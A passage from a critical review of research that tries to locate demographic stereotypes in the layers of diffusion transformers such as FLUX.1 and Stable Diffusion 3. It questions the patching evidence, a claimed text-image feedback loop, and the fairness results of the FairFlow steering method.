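| FLUX.1 | 26 | Unclear | No |
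| FLUX.1 | 54 | Spreading the attribute | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0 | Rough structure | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 | Rough structure | No |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3 | Writing in the attribute | No |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 19, 21, 22 | Spreading the attribute | No |

So the hubs in FLUX.1 may simply be the layers that matter most for every picture, but that doesn't fully explain the hubs in Stable Diffusion 3. The two tests aren't equivalent, because skipping a layer removes its whole update, while patching replaces the update with a similar one. A better control would repeat the patching with prompts that differ in an ordinary word, such as "red coat" and "blue coat". If the same layers scored highest, they would not be specific to demographic attributes.

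### What the similarity score rewards

LPIPS compares two images position by position, so a layer can get a high score by matching the target's layout. Suppose that the source picture shows a man standing at a workbench and the target shows a woman sitting in front of it. Copying one layer might make the man sit down, which changes a large part of the picture, and raise the similarity from 0.50 to 0.70. Copying another might turn him into a woman who is still standing, and raise it only to 0.60. The first layer would rank higher, although only the second changed the gender. (The numbers are invented.)

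Chen and colleagues assume that changing only the demographic word leaves the rest of the picture fairly stable. But in *Strike a POSE*, changing the gender word often changed the pose too, so early layers might score highly because they determine the pose. Chen and colleagues could have checked this by running a gender classifier on the patched pictures and counting how often the gender changed.

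Both the patching and the measure of attention to the attribute word also rely on prompts that name the attribute. Zaleska and colleagues argue that such prompts can hide how the model determines the attribute when the prompt doesn't name it. To study the stereotype itself, researchers would need to change the concept and leave the attribute unnamed.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, developed a method that could identify which layers carry a stereotype. They run FLUX.1 twice, once with a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" and once with "a character walking through a desert". In selected blocks of the first run, they replace the text tokens with those from the second run, then check whether Batman still appears in the image.

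The researchers chose the blocks by calculating how much each word contributes to the image tokens through attention. In FLUX.1, replacing the text in these blocks removed famous characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals, which seem to depend on more of the network. The number of blocks needed also varied within a category such as artistic style. In PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer, they had to replace the text in six to eight of the 28 blocks to remove Picasso's style, but about 12 to remove Van Gogh's.

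A researcher could replace "an Iranian person" with "a person" in the same way and count the turbans. If a small set of blocks accounted for most of the turbans, those blocks would be where the nationality word has this effect. The varying results for animals and painters suggest that the blocks responsible could be different for turbans and beards.

### Does the picture feed the stereotype back into the text?

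Chen and colleagues claim that joint attention creates a feedback loop. If the mechanic in the emerging picture looks male, the text tokens shift toward "male", which makes the mechanic look more male.

Researchers looked for this loop in Stable Diffusion 3 using three prompts for each occupation: a neutral one, one that adds the stereotypical attribute, and one that adds the opposite attribute. They ran all three with the same seed and compared the text tokens inside the network. The neutral prompt's tokens soon became more similar to the stereotypical prompt's tokens than to the opposite prompt's. They also moved toward the stereotypical end of an axis between those two prompts and stayed there.

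The researchers argue that a neutral prompt would not align strongly with either side if information flowed only from text to image, but that isn't necessarily true. The neutral prompts that Wu, Nakashima and Garcia tested in older versions of Stable Diffusion already leaned masculine in the text encoder, before image generation began. Text tokens also take information from one another in every layer, so an initial lean could grow without any information from the image.

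Comparing denoising steps can help tell these explanations apart. The text encoders supply the same vectors at every step, and only the latent carries over from one step to the next. At the first step, the latent is pure noise, so any lean in the text tokens after the first layer must come from the text. If the emerging picture causes the lean, it should grow as the picture forms. Chen and colleagues sometimes describe their curves as changes during generation and sometimes as changes across layers, so it's unclear which pattern they found.

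The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers steered only the image tokens away from the stereotype, and the text tokens also moved away from it, so the image tokens must have influenced the text tokens.

However, the text tokens might reflect what is in the picture without having much effect on it. To test whether they influence the image in turn, the researchers could steer the image tokens again while holding the text tokens at their original values. If the steering then worked less well, the change in the text tokens must have contributed to its effect.

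There is related evidence from FLUX.1, but it concerns objects rather than stereotypes. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", where the model sometimes omits one of the objects. They trained linear probes on the key vectors of each object's word to predict whether that object would appear in the finished image. Probes in early layers did little better than chance, while the best probe in the middle layers was right 91% of the time. In one example, the probes' estimate for each object began to rise at the step where that object became visible in the model's forecast of the finished image.

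Shifting the key vectors in the direction that represents a missing object made FLUX.1 more likely to draw what the prompt asked for. Its score on a standard test rose from 81% to 92% for prompts with two objects, and from 18% to 40% for prompts with six. So text tokens pick up information from the picture, and changing them affects the picture.

But this loop seems to work in the opposite direction from the one Chen and colleagues propose. When an object is missing, the text tokens signal its absence, which makes the model more likely to draw it. The signal fades once the object appears. This would correct an omission, whereas a stereotype loop would strengthen whatever had already appeared. The experiments by Baek and colleagues show that feedback is possible in this kind of network, but not that it amplifies stereotypes.

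### Steering the selected layers

FairFlow tests the hubs by changing them. For each hub and each attribute, it learns a vector c and adds it to the image tokens:

h′ = h + αc

The number α sets the strength. The method then rescales h′ to the length of h, so the activations stay in their usual range. Like the patching, it acts only while t is between 1.0 and 0.7.

To learn the vectors, Chen and colleagues again use pairs of prompts that differ in a demographic word. They adjust the vectors until a steered source run has hub activations and a predicted velocity close to those of the target run. A penalty on long vectors discourages irrelevant changes, such as different lighting. They used 30 occupations for tracing and training, then tested the vectors on 100 others with the prompt "a photo of a face of a [occupation]" and six seeds per occupation. They labeled the people in the pictures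 with DeepFace, a face-analysis system.

Their fairness score for k groups with shares p₁ to p_k is

F = 1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / [2(1 − 1/k)]

For two genders, with p as the share of the less common one, this becomes

F = 1 − 2(½ − p) = 2p

The score is therefore twice the minority's share. The unmodified FLUX.1 scored 0.084 for gender, a minority share of 4.2%, and FairFlow raised this to 0.600, or 30%. In Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow raised the share from 5.7% to 29.9%. The scores for race also improved, from 0.164 to 0.489 in FLUX.1 and from 0.176 to 0.656 in Stable Diffusion 3, but they can't be converted to a single percentage because there are more than two groups.

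These shares are probably averages over occupations. If the researchers had pooled all the pictures, a share of 4.2% would mean FLUX.1 drew almost everyone as the same gender, which doesn't fit Kolli and colleagues' results for mechanics and dancers.

The operator chooses which way to steer each picture, and how often to steer each way, so an even split would partly reflect a choice made outside the model, as with DiffLens. That choice also affects how good a score of 0.600 is. If the direction was random for each of the six pictures, even perfect steering would average only about 0.69 per occupation. If exactly half of the pictures were steered each way, perfect steering would score 1, and a 30% share for the less common gender would mean that steering toward it succeeded about 60% of the time, assuming that steering the other way always succeeded.

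Changing the text can also shift the balance considerably. Weak Guidance, which adds the attribute to the text vectors, reached 0.486 for gender in FLUX.1. Fair Diffusion reached 0.648 in Stable Diffusion 3, slightly more than FairFlow, but lowered the image-quality score from 0.749 to 0.484. FairFlow had little effect on quality when it steered gender or race alone. FairFlow is a practical advance over these methods, but that doesn't prove the stereotype is located in the hubs.

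### Random layers work too

The best test of the location is a comparison with other layers. Chen and colleagues report one for Stable Diffusion 3:

| Steering | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race | Image quality when steering gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.749 |
| Hubs, default strength | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.739 |
| Hubs, weaker | 0.467 | 0.396 | 0.721 |
| Hubs, stronger | 0.621 | 0.598 | 0.656 |
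| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.749 |
| "Bottom" layers | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.749 |
| Hubs, unoptimized vectors | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.749 |

Steering random layers raised the minority gender's share to 21.5%, an increase about two thirds as large as the one from steering the hubs. The proportion was similar for race. The hubs are better places to steer, but they are not the only layers that can change a person's gender or race.

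The gap between hubs and random layers may also be partly due to steering strength. Steering random layers left image quality unchanged, which suggests they could have been steered harder. For race, they did better than the hubs did at the weaker setting. A fair comparison would increase the strength for each set of layers until image quality fell by the same amount, then compare the fairness scores.

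The random set is also hard to interpret without more detail. If the researchers drew six of the 24 layers without excluding the hubs, the set would contain 1.5 hubs on average. They report one result rather than the spread over many random sets, so we can't tell how unusual the hubs' score is. The comparison also depends on whether they trained new vectors for the random layers, because vectors trained for the hubs would probably work less well elsewhere.

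The "bottom" layers could be the ones with the lowest patching scores or the first six layers of the network. In the first case, steering worked best in the highest-scoring layers, less well in random ones and worst in the lowest-scoring ones, which would be good evidence that the patching scores are informative. In the second case, the bottom layers include three of the six hubs, yet steering them worked less well than steering random layers, which would count against the early hubs.

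Unfortunately, Chen and colleagues report no such comparison for FLUX.1, whose four sharp peaks are the stronger evidence for a precise location.

### Control is not the same as storage

The most puzzling result is in the last row of the table, where the researchers used the plain difference between the activations of the target and source runs as the steering vector and fairness hardly changed. If the hubs represented gender as a simple direction, this difference should have had some effect. It may have been too small, or irrelevant differences between the two pictures may have masked it. The researchers conclude that the vectors need optimization.

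But a successful edit is weaker evidence about location when the vector is optimized. Training searches for any vector that moves the model's output toward the target, so it can find one that works through a layer that doesn't normally determine the attribute. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that in language models, causal tracing did not indicate which layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where the fact was not stored. It concludes that where a fact is stored and where to edit it are separate questions, so a successful edit doesn't confirm a claim about location.

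FairFlow's success with new occupations supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained one set of vectors for each attribute and applied it to 100 occupations not used in training. A vector that can make both a mechanic and a nurse look more male represents gender in general, not the association between "nurse" and women. That association could be in other layers, in the text encoders or spread over much of the network.
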